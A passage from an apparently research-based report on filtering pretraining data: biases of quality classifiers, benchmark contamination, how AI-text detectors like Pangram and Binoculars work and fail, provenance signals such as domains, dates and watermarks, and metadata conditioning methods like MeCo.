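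Language models also appear to favor machine-written text when they act as raters. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a study of educational feedback, models scored feedback they had written higher than human experts did, and scored teaching assistants' feedback lower. The study links this to earlier findings that models give higher ratings to text that is more predictable to them. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that models reviewing scientific papers favored papers written by models. When a model polished the wording of human-written papers without changing their content, review scores rose with the proportion of text polished. Neither study had models rate web pages for training.

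The evidence from pretraining data is harder to interpret. *It's All Training* (2026) used FineWeb-Edu's classifier to score 100 English documents from each of six corpora. SYNTH, a fully synthetic corpus, scored highest, while FineWeb averaged 1.21. But SYNTH consists of questions, reasoning and answers that its developers generated for training, whereas FineWeb consists of text from the web, so SYNTH might have scored higher because its documents are more educational.

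Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment avoids this problem by comparing two versions of the same pages. But a language model wrote all the rewritten versions, so the higher scores could come from the encyclopaedic style, the machine-written prose or both. Separating these effects would require comparing the pages with versions that people rewrote in an encyclopaedic style, or that a model rewrote in a plain style.

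Tripto and colleagues found no clear preference for machine-written text when they compared human comments on YouTube videos with comments that language models had generated for the same videos. The classifier gave both similar scores for educational value. The whole pipeline kept the human comments at about the same rate as the most varied set of generated ones, and kept fewer comments from the more repetitive sets. But almost all the comments scored low, so a preference would have been hard to detect.

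To test this directly, researchers could train one classifier on human-written examples and another on machine-written examples of the same subjects and quality. Both would then score pairs of pages that make the same claims, one human-written and one machine-written. No published study appears to have done this. Results from search and reviewing make a preference plausible, but its size in pretraining filters is unknown.

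### Text that resembles a test

There is more direct evidence that classifiers favor question-and-answer text. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained a family of French and English models and investigated how benchmark questions get into training data. They mixed 35 test items into 99,965 ordinary web documents and had four classifiers rank all 100,000. Fifteen of the items came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and ten from GPQA (hard science questions).

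DCLM's classifier put all 25 MMLU and GSM8K items in the top 5 percent of the collection. If a developer kept only that part, the items would go from 1 in 4,000 documents to 1 in 200. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked test items highly, though less consistently. Godey and colleagues attribute this to how the two classifiers were trained. DCLM's reference set is full of short questions with direct answers, and FineWeb-Edu's instructions are to look for material suited to teaching. The team's own classifier, which rates general quality, did not rank test items much higher than other documents.

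This matters because websites copy benchmark questions along with their answers. Godey and colleagues found exact matches for 24 percent of MMLU's questions in the training data of OLMo 2, which used DCLM's data, compared with 1 percent for the first OLMo. Some matches are meaningless, since a question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" could appear anywhere. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model was 6.2 percentage points more accurate on the matched questions than on the rest. But Mistral 7B, a model from another company, had a gap of 5.4 points, so the matched questions may be easier or more widespread on the web.

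Developers usually choose classifiers by their effect on benchmark scores. If a classifier also increases the share of benchmark questions in the data, part of the improvement in scores may come from training on those questions.

### Why developers still use classifiers

Despite these errors, filtering improves models on average, and leaked test questions can't easily explain all of the gain. Godey and colleagues trained four models of 1.5 billion parameters, each on 50 billion tokens. One used an unfiltered corpus, two used the parts their own classifier rated highly, and one used FineWeb-Edu. The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on the top 10 percent by their own classifier did best on five standard tests. That classifier hardly raised test items in its ranking, so its gain probably comes from better data.

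A filter can improve a model on average and still misjudge many individual documents. If it removes a hundred pages of spam and one good interview with a radiologist, the model will probably do better on most tests. Losing the interview matters only for questions it could have helped answer, and standard benchmarks include few questions about how AI performs in hospitals. Filtering can also be too strict, as in a 2021 study cited by Gururangan and colleagues, where aggressive use of a filter like GPT-3's made models worse at several tasks.

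### Proposed repairs

The simplest change is a lower cutoff. Emami Gohari and colleagues report that lowering the cutoff for FineWeb-Edu's classifier from 3 to 2 raises the number of tokens kept from 1.3 trillion to 5.4 trillion, out of FineWeb's 15 trillion. This would recover many good pages but also admit many bad ones, because the classifier would still rank pages the same way.

Combining several classifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. The three that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested build on the same language model, and all three scored the rewritten text higher, so averaging them would not fix the problem. Lucy and colleagues found more variety when they compared a classifier with a perplexity score. Both used Wikipedia as their reference, but their topic rankings had a correlation of only 0.38, where 1 would mean the same order.

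Godey and colleagues combined these two kinds of measure for their French data, keeping pages that did well on one and at least moderately on the other, about 715 billion tokens in all. This gives a page with unusual wording but solid content a better chance than requiring it to do well on both. The radiologist's transcript would still need a high rating from the classifier, since it would probably do moderately at best on perplexity.

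Ranking pages within each topic, as Olmo 3's developers did, addresses another large source of bias. In Lucy and colleagues' analysis, many topics affected quality scores more than location or whether the author was an individual. If pages about home repair are ranked only against one another, a classifier's preference for news can't eliminate them. Ranking within topics doesn't remove the bias towards a particular style, though. In all 26 subject areas that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz examined, the rewritten pages had higher average scores. A polished forecast about AI would still tend to outrank a messy transcript about AI.

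Developers can also train the classifier to favor different qualities. Godey and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B rate 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality based on accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness to a general reader. They then trained a small model to predict the ratings. On 10,000 test documents, it seldom confused low quality with high. Of the 1,462 documents that the large model had rated low, the small one rated 77 high, and of the 2,493 rated high, it rated 32 low.

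These criteria mention accuracy, which FineWeb-Edu's instructions don't, but a model can't reliably judge accuracy from the page alone. When Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the defect checklist their human annotators had used, the models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect. The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.92 on a similar scale. A small classifier that imitates such a model and reads only the first 512 tokens of each document, as Godey and colleagues' does, will probably do worse.

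The broader criteria may also hurt performance on benchmarks. Godey and colleagues' main models scored lower than most recent models of similar size. They did better when a language model judged their writing, but such judges may have the same preference for predictable prose that affects ratings of training data. The team suggests that other choices, including how it packed documents together for training, may have lowered the benchmark scores. The comparison therefore can't show how much the new criteria helped or hurt.

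Another fix is to judge lines instead of whole documents. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) argues that simple rules leave a lot of poor text in a corpus and can discard clean text. It used a language model to label individual lines in FineWeb pages, grouped the labels into nine categories and trained a smaller model to apply them to 10 billion tokens. A developer could use this method to delete the ScanCloud advert from the radiologist's interview and keep her comments. It would be less useful for the 2023 article, where every sentence is well formed but the prediction lacks evidence.

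All of these changes need checking against human judgement. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* recommends comparing a model's ratings with those of human experts on a representative sample, to measure the size and direction of the bias. Gururangan and colleagues suggest a set of standard tests that would show what each filter excludes. For writing about AI, developers could ask people who know the field to judge a few hundred pages on either side of the cutoff, including transcripts and pages by people outside the software industry, and then count the good pages the filter rejected and the bad pages it kept.

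## Detecting machine-written text

An AI-text detector estimates from the text alone whether a language model wrote it. Some detectors learn from labelled examples of human and machine writing. Others measure how predictable the text is to existing language models, which requires no labelled examples. Unlike watermarking, neither method needs help from the company whose model wrote the text.

### Learning from labelled examples

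Visokay and colleagues estimated the amount of AI text on the web mainly with Open Pangram, a free detector from Pangram Labs. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) explain in *EditLens* how they built it. They collected reviews, stories, news articles and educational web pages that people had written before 2022. They then used GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a counterpart to each text, and to edit the human texts following instructions that ranged from "Fix any mistakes" to "Make it more descriptive". The whole dataset, including 60,000 training examples, cost about $530 to produce.

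The pairing stops a detector from learning differences in subject instead of differences in writing. *LLMTrace* (Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues, 2025), another collection of training examples, also matches the lengths of human and machine texts, since a detector could otherwise tell them apart by length.

Thai and colleagues next scored how much the model had changed each text. One of their measures compares short phrases by meaning:

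change = 1 − (phrases in the edited text that match the original ÷ all phrases in the edited text)

If 80 of 100 phrases match, the change score is 0.2. They then trained existing language models to predict this score from the edited text alone. Open Pangram builds on Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with about three billion parameters. The detector flags texts that score above a threshold chosen by the user. Visokay and colleagues chose a threshold that flagged 1 percent of the human-written texts in a test set.

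### Comparing two models' predictions

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) presents Binoculars, a detector that needs no examples from the models it is meant to detect. It starts from perplexity, which some quality filters also use. Models tend to choose words that other models find likely, so machine-written text usually has low perplexity. An odd prompt can break this pattern. When GPT-4 wrote a passage about a capybara who was an astrophysicist, the paper's scoring model gave it a higher perplexity than the average human text.

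Binoculars therefore compares how surprising a text is with how surprising a model's own choices would be in the same place. It uses two related models, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct. For a text of L tokens, let xᵢ be the token at position i. Let pᵢ(v) and qᵢ(v) be the probabilities that Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, respectively, give to each possible token v at that position. Then

surprise = −(1/L) Σᵢ log qᵢ(xᵢ)

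expected surprise = −(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log qᵢ(v)

score = surprise ÷ expected surprise

The surprise is the logarithm of the perplexity. The expected surprise is what it would average if Falcon-7B had picked each token.

Suppose only three words could come next. Falcon-7B gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and Falcon-7B-Instruct gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The expected surprise is 1.08. If the writer uses the most likely word, the actual surprise is 0.51, so the ratio of actual to expected surprise is 0.47. The ratio rises to 2.14 if the writer uses the least likely word. Over a whole human-written document, the ratio averages about 1. Binoculars flags any text that scores below 0.901, which includes the capybara passage, at 0.73.

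Binoculars also gives low scores to text that models have memorised. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and Binoculars flagged three of the eleven famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried as machine-written. They note that this could be a drawback when removing machine-written text from a training corpus.

### The cost of checking every page

Both methods run a model with billions of parameters on every page. In the web study, Open Pangram processed 30.1 texts per second and Binoculars 10.6. At those speeds, Open Pangram would take about 10 years to process the 9.7 billion documents that Olmo 3's developers had left after removing duplicates, and Binoculars would take about 29 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would cut this to about 4 and 11 days. That is feasible for a large developer, but far slower than a fastText quality classifier.

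Commercial detectors would cost much more. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared Pangram 4.1 with general-purpose models prompted to judge who wrote a text. Checking 1,000 documents averaging 751 words cost $376 with Pangram and $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. At those rates, checking 9.7 billion documents of that length would cost about $3.6 billion with Pangram and $260 million with GPT-6.1 Sol. A developer could instead label a sample this way and train a small classifier to imitate the labels, as FineWeb-Edu's developers did with quality ratings.

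### Accuracy on test collections

The best detectors now make very few mistakes on clean English prose. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, October 2025) found near-zero error rates for Pangram, while open-source detectors flagged up to 78 percent of human text as machine-written. A year later, Desai and colleagues found that Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97 percent of fully machine-written texts across 24 public datasets. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one.

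Those human texts were cleaner than a web crawl. Desai and colleagues left out all non-English text, machine-translated spam and old web snippets with AI-written summaries attached, because they could not be sure people had written them. That was sensible for measuring how often detectors wrongly flag human writing, but a filter for training data has to handle such pages.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested how easily a model can avoid detection by imitating a particular writer. In June 2026 it gave three commercial detectors 495 human passages from before 2022 and two sets of 297 machine-written passages.

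| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain machine writing missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | Under 1% | 18% | 29% |

Content farms have little reason to imitate a scientist, but some might pay for software that rewords text to escape detection. *IdeaLens* (2026) includes a test on 200 machine-written documents reworded this way. Pangram 4 caught 78.5 percent of them, and the open EditLens-3B caught none.

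Detectors also give conflicting labels to some texts. Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. GPTZero's label differed from Pangram's on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labelled as AI.

### False positives on pages from before 2022

A detector may make different errors on shop pages and forums than on essays and news. Labelling millions of web pages by hand is impractical, so Visokay and colleagues used 30 Common Crawl snapshots from 2019 to 2021 as a control. Language models had written very little of the web at that time, so the team treated almost every flag as a false positive.

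Open Pangram flagged 4.5 percent of the English-only pages, far more than the 1 percent its threshold had allowed on test data. Binoculars flagged 3.0 percent. To check whether these flags were errors, Visokay and colleagues ran the commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages, including 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. Pangram 4 flagged two pages, neither of which Open Pangram had flagged.

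The false-positive rate allows a correction to the overall share of machine-written pages. If π is that share, then

flagged share = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false-positive rate

where sensitivity is the share of machine-written pages that the detector flags. Rearranging gives

π = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 72 percent and a false-positive rate of 4.5 percent flags 20 percent of pages. The corrected share of machine-written pages is (0.20 − 0.045) ÷ (0.72 − 0.045), or 23 percent. Visokay and colleagues used a version of this correction that combines both detectors and lets error rates vary with features such as language, domain type and page length. It also allows for changes in those rates since 2021, because error rates measured on older pages may not hold for newer human writing.

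Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a large set of web pages known to be machine-written. Visokay and colleagues used test collections and excluded those that overlapped with a detector's training data. For Open Pangram, excluding them lowered the estimated sensitivity on fully machine-written English text from 0.899 to 0.725. Using the higher figure would have understated the amount of AI text by roughly 20 percent.

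Binoculars had a similar sensitivity, 0.727, on one large English collection. But the fitted model implies that on real web pages Binoculars flags machine-written text hardly more often than human text. A developer who chose it for its benchmark results might therefore remove many good pages and very little machine-written text.

### What a filter would do to a million pages

The correction works for totals but can't identify which flagged pages are mistakes, and a filter has to decide about each page. Suppose 24 percent of a million pages are machine-written and a detector catches 90 percent of them. These error rates are illustrative. The detector removes 216,000 of the 240,000 machine-written pages. The number of human pages it removes depends on its false-positive rate:

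| | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Human pages lost, out of 760,000 | 7,600 | 38,000 |
| Machine-written pages remaining | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Human pages as a share of those removed | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Machine-written share of remaining pages | 3.1% | 3.2% |

A detector with a 5 percent false-positive rate would wrongly remove about 50,000 pages from a million pages dating from 2020. Almost everything it removed would be human writing, so it makes sense to run detectors only on newer pages.

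Requiring two detectors to agree protects more human writing. Only 0.3 percent of the old English pages, including those that also contained another language, were flagged by both detectors in the web study. But the two detectors both flagged only 58 percent of the machine-written texts in the large English collection. At those rates, filtering the same million pages would remove about 2,300 human pages and leave about 101,000 machine-written ones. If Binoculars is as weak on web pages as the fitted model implies, many more machine-written pages would remain.

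Judging whole sites instead of single pages may not solve the problem of false positives. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives cluster within domains, probably because a site's template triggers them. If a detector wrongly flags one page of a plumber's site as machine-written, it may wrongly flag the rest too.

### Short, edited, translated and spoken text

Short pages give a detector less evidence, and Open Pangram needs at least 50 words. Binoculars had a false-positive rate of 6.9 percent on old pages in English of 500 to 900 characters and 1.3 percent on those of 1,800 characters or more. Open Pangram showed the opposite pattern, with 3.7 percent on the shorter pages and 5.9 percent on the longer ones. Newer detectors can do well on short text. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that its detector for mathematical writing catches more than 88 percent of machine-written prose passages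 under 100 words.

Edited text is difficult partly because people disagree about what should count. On human texts that a model had polished, *SnapJudge* reports these detection rates:

| Amount of polishing | EditLens (Llama version) | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely minor | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| Minor | 12.9% | 6.4% |
| Major | 65.1% | 18.2% |

A developer who wants to keep experts' grammar-checked articles might welcome the low rates in the first two rows. Many detectors also have a "mixed" label for text written by both a person and a model. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT and found that counting "mixed" as AI raised false positives. GPTZero's false positives rose tenfold when low-confidence labels counted too.

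In languages other than English, the free detectors miss most machine writing. Visokay and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 0.151 for Binoculars and 0.363 for Open Pangram on a collection covering eight languages. Pangram 4 reached 0.708 on the same texts, so the low scores are due more to the free detectors' limits than to the texts. Hans and colleagues attribute Binoculars' weakness to its Falcon models, which write poorly in the less common languages they tested. At a sensitivity of 0.151, a filter would miss about 85 of every 100 machine-written pages.

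Machine translation also complicates detection, because a program produces the wording of content that came from a person. Pangram reports that version 3.3 was slightly more likely than its predecessor to flag human text translated with Google Translate. A detector might therefore flag the machine-translated Dutch transcripts described earlier, even if the original speakers had improvised every word.

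The main test collections consist of written text, so they provide little evidence of how well detectors work on speech. Pangram's documentation recommends its detector for long samples in complete sentences, which rules out raw captions. Transcription errors may also cause Binoculars to miss machine-written scripts. Random strings of tokens score about 1.35, well above the human average, so misheard words such as "scaffold fracture" should push a transcript's score towards the human range.

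### Bias against non-native writers

The best-known evidence of bias in detectors is a 2023 study described in *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026). Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. The average false-positive rate was 61.3 percent, and 89 of the essays were flagged by at least one detector. The rate fell to 11.6 percent after a language model revised the essays. A likely explanation is that writers with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words, which detectors that rely on perplexity can misclassify as machine-written.

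More recent detectors seem to have reduced this bias, at least for essays. Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on essays by people learning English and on grammar-corrected versions of the same essays, and it classified 99.67 percent of each set correctly. Pangram reports that its version 3.3 produces fewer false positives on non-native writing. Desai and colleagues also measured near-zero error rates, though they don't give a separate figure for non-native writers.

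On the web, mixing languages may now be a bigger problem than simple vocabulary. Open Pangram flagged 28.5 percent of old pages that mixed English with another language, about six times its rate on English-only pages. Binoculars flagged 2.8 percent of the mixed-language pages. Some of these pages may be English articles with menus in another language, so the rates don't directly measure bias against non-native writers. But people who work in two languages are more likely to publish such pages. Open Pangram might therefore flag the Korean engineer's bilingual chatbot review from the earlier example, even if it had passed the language filter.

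### Phrases that give a text away

Some machine-written pages contain obvious signs, such as a chatbot's refusal or an opening like "Sure! Here is the article". A developer can search for these phrases with very little computation, but how often they appear depends on the model. Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, examined DetectRL, a collection of texts for testing detectors. They found that 94.7 percent of the texts from an early Claude model began with "Here is" or something similar. In an equally large set of ChatGPT texts, only eight did.

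A detector trained on the Claude texts learned to rely on their opening sentences. This can inflate its test results, because the same openings appear in the test data. The detector also has less evidence to use once a publisher deletes the first sentence, and anyone can make human writing look machine-written by adding such an opening. Tolstykh and colleagues removed refusals and formatting marks from their collection to prevent shortcuts like this.

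The words AI favours are harder to remove than its openings. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" was 27.1 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text, and "additionally" 6.1 times. If those ratios held and AI text made up 24 percent of the words on the web, about a tenth of the uses of "notably" and a third of those of "additionally" would still come from people.

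These ratios will change as developers release models that favor different words and people learn to delete or imitate the familiar ones. Phrase lists can also remove good writing about AI. For example, a rule that deletes every page containing "As a language model" would delete an article that quotes the phrase while explaining why chatbots refuse requests.

### Machine-written does not mean worthless

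Even a perfect detector would be a poor filter for low-quality speculation, because it would remove the careful machine-written pivot-table tutorial in the earlier table and keep the baseless human-written forum post. If the radiologist asked a model to tidy her account of the scan-reading software, a detector that counted model-edited text as machine-written would remove her account too. A detector would also flag much of the synthetic text that Olmo 3's developers deliberately included in its midtraining data.

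Removing machine-written text also increases the share of the corpus made up of poor human writing. If a perfect detector deleted 240,000 of a million pages, every remaining page, including those with baseless human-written predictions about AI, would make up about 32 percent more of the corpus.

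## Using source, date and labels to judge a document

Quality classifiers and AI-text detectors score a document by its wording. A person reading the radiologist article would probably also check who published it and when. Developers can make similar checks using provenance signals, which are information about where a document came from.

| Signal | What it records | Who can fake or remove it | Does it survive crawling and text extraction? |
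|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | The site that served the page | Anyone who buys an expired domain | Yes, if the developer stores the address |
| Link centrality | How many well-linked sites link to the domain | People who buy or sell links | Yes, by looking up the domain |
| Crawl date | When the crawler saved the page | Only whoever runs the crawler | Yes |
| Publication date | When the publisher says the page appeared | The publisher | Often lost |
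| Author or channel | The name or account behind the work | Anyone can invent a byline, and accounts change hands | Only if the developer stores it |
| Text watermark | That a particular company's model chose the words | Anyone who rewords the text | Yes |
| Content credentials | A signed history of a file | Anyone can delete them, but forging a signature is hard | Rarely |
| Disclosure label | A statement that AI helped make the work | The creator, by not declaring it | Usually lost |

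### Domains, reputation and links

A domain blocklist takes little compute because a program only has to compare addresses. It removes known spam but leaves most poor text in place. *FLUX* reports a test that filtered only by web address and language. This left 42.4 billion tokens after deduplication, 71 percent more than a standard pipeline left, but the extra text did not make the trained model more capable.

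Blocklists also go out of date. If NewsGuard's list of AI content farms kept growing at the rate the company reported in March 2026, a copy from that month would lack about half of the farms known by December.

A domain can keep its good reputation after it changes hands, as with the nonprofit's old address that now hosts generic blog posts. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01 percent of a large image dataset for about $60 by buying expired domains. Some current owners deliberately serve bad text by running tarpits, programs that trap AI crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from three anti-AI tools in Common Crawl, and one tarpit page in FineWeb.

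A developer can admit only sources with a good reputation, instead of blocking bad ones. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes an open language model, took its data on software changes from projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that had more than ten stars, the site's equivalent of likes. For news, a developer could use ratings from an organisation such as Media Bias/Fact Check. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how AI models judge news outlets, used those ratings but described them as contested and centred on the English-speaking world.

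Such ratings favour large institutions because raters have time to assess only a small part of the web. The personal blog where the Korean engineer reviews chatbots would probably have no rating. A developer who treated unrated sites as unreliable would discard the engineer's review, however accurate it was.

Link centrality covers far more sites, but it has a similar bias. Visokay and colleagues found that the least central of their six tiers contains 90 percent of domains and about two-fifths of pages, including small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. AI text is most common in this tier, but removing it would discard about 11 pages with AI text and 29 without from every 100 pages on the web. The share of pages with AI text would fall only from about 24 to 21 percent. In the DCLM team's test of PageRank, keeping the top fifth of pages lowered the model's average score.

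### Dates and the 2022 cutoff

A crawl date shows that a page existed by a certain day, and the publisher can't change that date. A publication date is less reliable, because a content farm can backdate a new article or put today's date on an old one. Most pages have no publication date in their code.

Deduplication can also erase useful dates. If a developer keeps only the latest copy of a page, as Olmo 3's developers did, a page first saved in 2019 might enter the corpus with a date of 2024. A developer who wants to use age as evidence of human authorship should record the date when the same text was first captured.

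OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of pages with AI text grew by only 0.2 percentage points a year from January 2019 to February 2023. A corpus limited to pages crawled before ChatGPT's release would contain very little text from language models, though it would still include older machine translations and template spam. Applying this cutoff doesn't require a detector, which could misjudge a page because of its author's style.

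The date cutoff would also leave the corpus with almost nothing true about present AI systems. It would remove the March 2023 article about radiologists, but also the 2024 interview with the radiologist and any report on whether hospitals still employed radiologists at the end of 2025. The remaining text about AI would be research on older systems, along with news, forecasts and fiction from before most people had used a chatbot. Careless predictions from 2021 would stay in the corpus without the later evidence against them.

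A developer could reduce this loss by accepting all kinds of sites up to 2022 and only trusted sites after that. The corpus would then include recent facts, but its account of modern AI would come mostly from large institutions. Another option is to keep recent pages and show the model their dates. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier work that used timestamps this way to train time-aware models.

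### Authors, watermarks and labels

A byline is weak evidence because anyone can invent an author, as the operator of the egg site did. A channel name is more useful because it lets a developer compare everything the account has published, although the account's owner can change.

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Google's SynthID-Text uses a secret key and the preceding words to give each possible next word a random score. It then draws several candidates from the model's usual probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them, which tends to select high-scoring words.

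A simplified version has one round with two candidates, each scoring 0 or 1. If the candidates are different words, the winner scores 1 with probability 3/4. If they are the same word, the probability is 1/2, as in ordinary text. Suppose the candidates differ half the time. A watermarked text of 400 words would then average about 0.625. Ordinary text of that length would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.025, so it would almost never score that high by chance.

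The pattern survives crawling because it is in the words themselves. Translation or heavy rewording weakens it, and it is also weaker in short or factual passages where the model has little choice of words. Checking for it requires the key. A content farm can avoid it by using an open model without a watermark, so a missing watermark isn't evidence that a person wrote the text.

Content credentials are signed records that list the tool that made a file and any later edits. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations. The signature makes tampering easy to detect, but the record is lost when someone copies the text into a new page. The standard is mainly used for images, audio and video, and a pipeline that keeps only a transcript discards the record. Even a valid signature confirms only who signed the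 file, not whether its claims about AI are correct.

Disclosure labels depend on honest creators. Russell and colleagues found in their audit that newspapers rarely disclose their use of AI. YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic synthetic footage but not AI help with a script. The transcript of an unlabelled video could therefore be entirely machine-written, while a video labelled for its synthetic footage could contain an expert's own words.

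### Showing the source to the model

Deleting a page based on any of these signals also removes its accurate content. Metadata conditioning keeps the page and shows the model the page's source during training, so that the model can learn how sources differ.

*Steerable by Design* (2026) gives a formula for what happens without this information. A model that doesn't know the source f has to infer it from the text so far:

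p(next word | text) = Σ_f p(next word | text, f) × p(f | text)

Suppose a sentence begins "By 2025, hospitals will employ", and the source is equally likely to be a medical journal or a content farm. The probability that the next word is "no" is 0.02 in the journal and 0.40 on the content farm. The model should give "no" a probability of 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.40, or 0.21, if the input doesn't identify the source, but 0.02 if it identifies the source as the journal.

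### How junk data reduces what a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested how much difference a source label can make when most of the training data is useless. They invented people with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects, employers and workplaces, and generated biographies from sentence templates. Because they had chosen every fact, they could calculate how many bits of knowledge a trained model had stored. Models similar to GPT-2 stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each biography about 1,000 times in varied wording, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100 times.

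Allen-Zhu and Li then made the useful biographies only one-eighth of the training tokens. The other seven-eighths described 100 million other invented people, each of whom appeared so rarely that the model had almost no chance of learning anything about them. The researchers trained the model for eight times as long, so it still saw each useful biography 100 times.

In some runs, they also put a special token at the start of every useful biography. This imitates adding "wikipedia.org" to every Wikipedia paragraph. The model received no other information about what the token meant.

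| Other training data | Times the model saw each useful biography | Useful knowledge stored, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100% |
| Junk | 100 | 5% |
| Junk | 300 | 33% |
| Junk | 600 | 67% |
| Junk | 1,000 | 77% |
| Junk, with a token on useful biographies | 100 | 50% |
| Junk, with a token on useful biographies | 300 | 100% |
| The same 1,000 people, repeated | 100 | 100% |

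Each biography contains about 48 bits of knowledge, not counting the name. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore learn the biographies of roughly two million people from clean data at 100 exposures. It could learn about 100,000 if the data also included junk, or about one million if the token was added to that mix.

The last row suggests that a thousand rewordings of one forecast may use up less of a model's capacity than a thousand pages of different invented details. But the experiment measured only capacity, and a model could still learn a repeated forecast as fact.

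The token worked under ideal conditions, since it marked all the useful text and none of the junk. Real domains are less consistent. For example, YouTube hosts both the radiologist's interview and videos that predict the end of medicine.

Large models may also cope better with some kinds of junk. Mohri and colleagues added random text, or documents with their words shuffled, to a sample of Common Crawl. Sufficiently large models performed as well as they had with the original sample alone. Shuffled documents even helped a model of 330 million parameters after enough training, except when the researchers added eight times as many as the original sample contained. But the researchers measured how well models predicted text, rather than how many facts they stored. Shuffled text is also easy to recognise without a label, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's junk looked exactly like the useful biographies.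 Polished speculation about AI is more like Allen-Zhu and Li's junk, because it resembles informed writing.

### MeCo and later tests

Gao and colleagues applied the idea to real web pages in a method called MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". It has two stages:

1. For the first 90 percent of training, each document begins with its domain, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The model reads this line, but its training loss counts only the document's own tokens, so it isn't trained to predict the domain.
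2. For the last 10 percent, the model trains on ordinary documents without domains, so that it also works when nobody supplies one.

A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 percent across ten tests, compared with 55.7 percent for standard training. The standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. Without the second stage, the score fell to 50.3 percent. The method also improved models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, though Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

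When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string, the score was still 56.7. The model apparently benefited from knowing which documents came from the same domain, whatever its name, rather than from learning which sites to trust.

The names did matter when people used the model. On a test of common sense without worked examples, the model's accuracy was 54.7 percent with no address in the prompt, 60.9 percent with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 percent with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. An invented address could also help, so a user can claim a reputable source for any prompt.

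In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) could not reproduce MeCo's gain with different data and tests. Their version, which mixed pages with and without addresses throughout training, needed only 60 billion tokens to match standard training on 100 billion. But this advantage appeared only when the prompt included five worked examples. Without them, the scores were nearly equal, at 46.9 and 46.7 percent. Labels for topic and rounded quality scores didn't speed up training.

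A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that more detailed labels did help. A two-digit quality score raised the average test score from 46.7 to 47.3 percent, while a one-digit score had no benefit. The domain alone gave 47.2 percent and the full web address 47.7 percent. Part of an address often summarises the page, so a model can learn to copy words from it. This copying seems to improve the model's predictions of the page more than its test scores. Supplying both the address and the quality score gave no lasting extra benefit.

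In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why longer prompts matter. They trained models on strings from artificial grammars, with labels that identified the rules behind some of the strings. Given the first five symbols of a string and no label, a model trained without labels completed it correctly 81 percent of the time, while a model trained with complete labels never did. With 25 symbols, the two scored 82 and 83 percent. The model trained with labels had learned to depend on them and needed more text to work out the rules without one. If this carries over to real language, such a model would be weakest on short questions such as "Will AI replace radiologists?"

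A label can also come from a model's judgement of a document. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate documents for style, expertise, educational value, factual content and efficiency. They then put a label from "low" to "high" at the start of each mathematics and code document and trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model. Its average score rose from 43.1 to 48.7 percent. Most of the gain was in mathematics and code, while accuracy on MMLU rose from 40.4 to 42.7 percent. A developer could use such labels to keep a careless forecast in the corpus and mark it as poor, though this depends on the model rating it accurately.

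### Learning which sources to rely on

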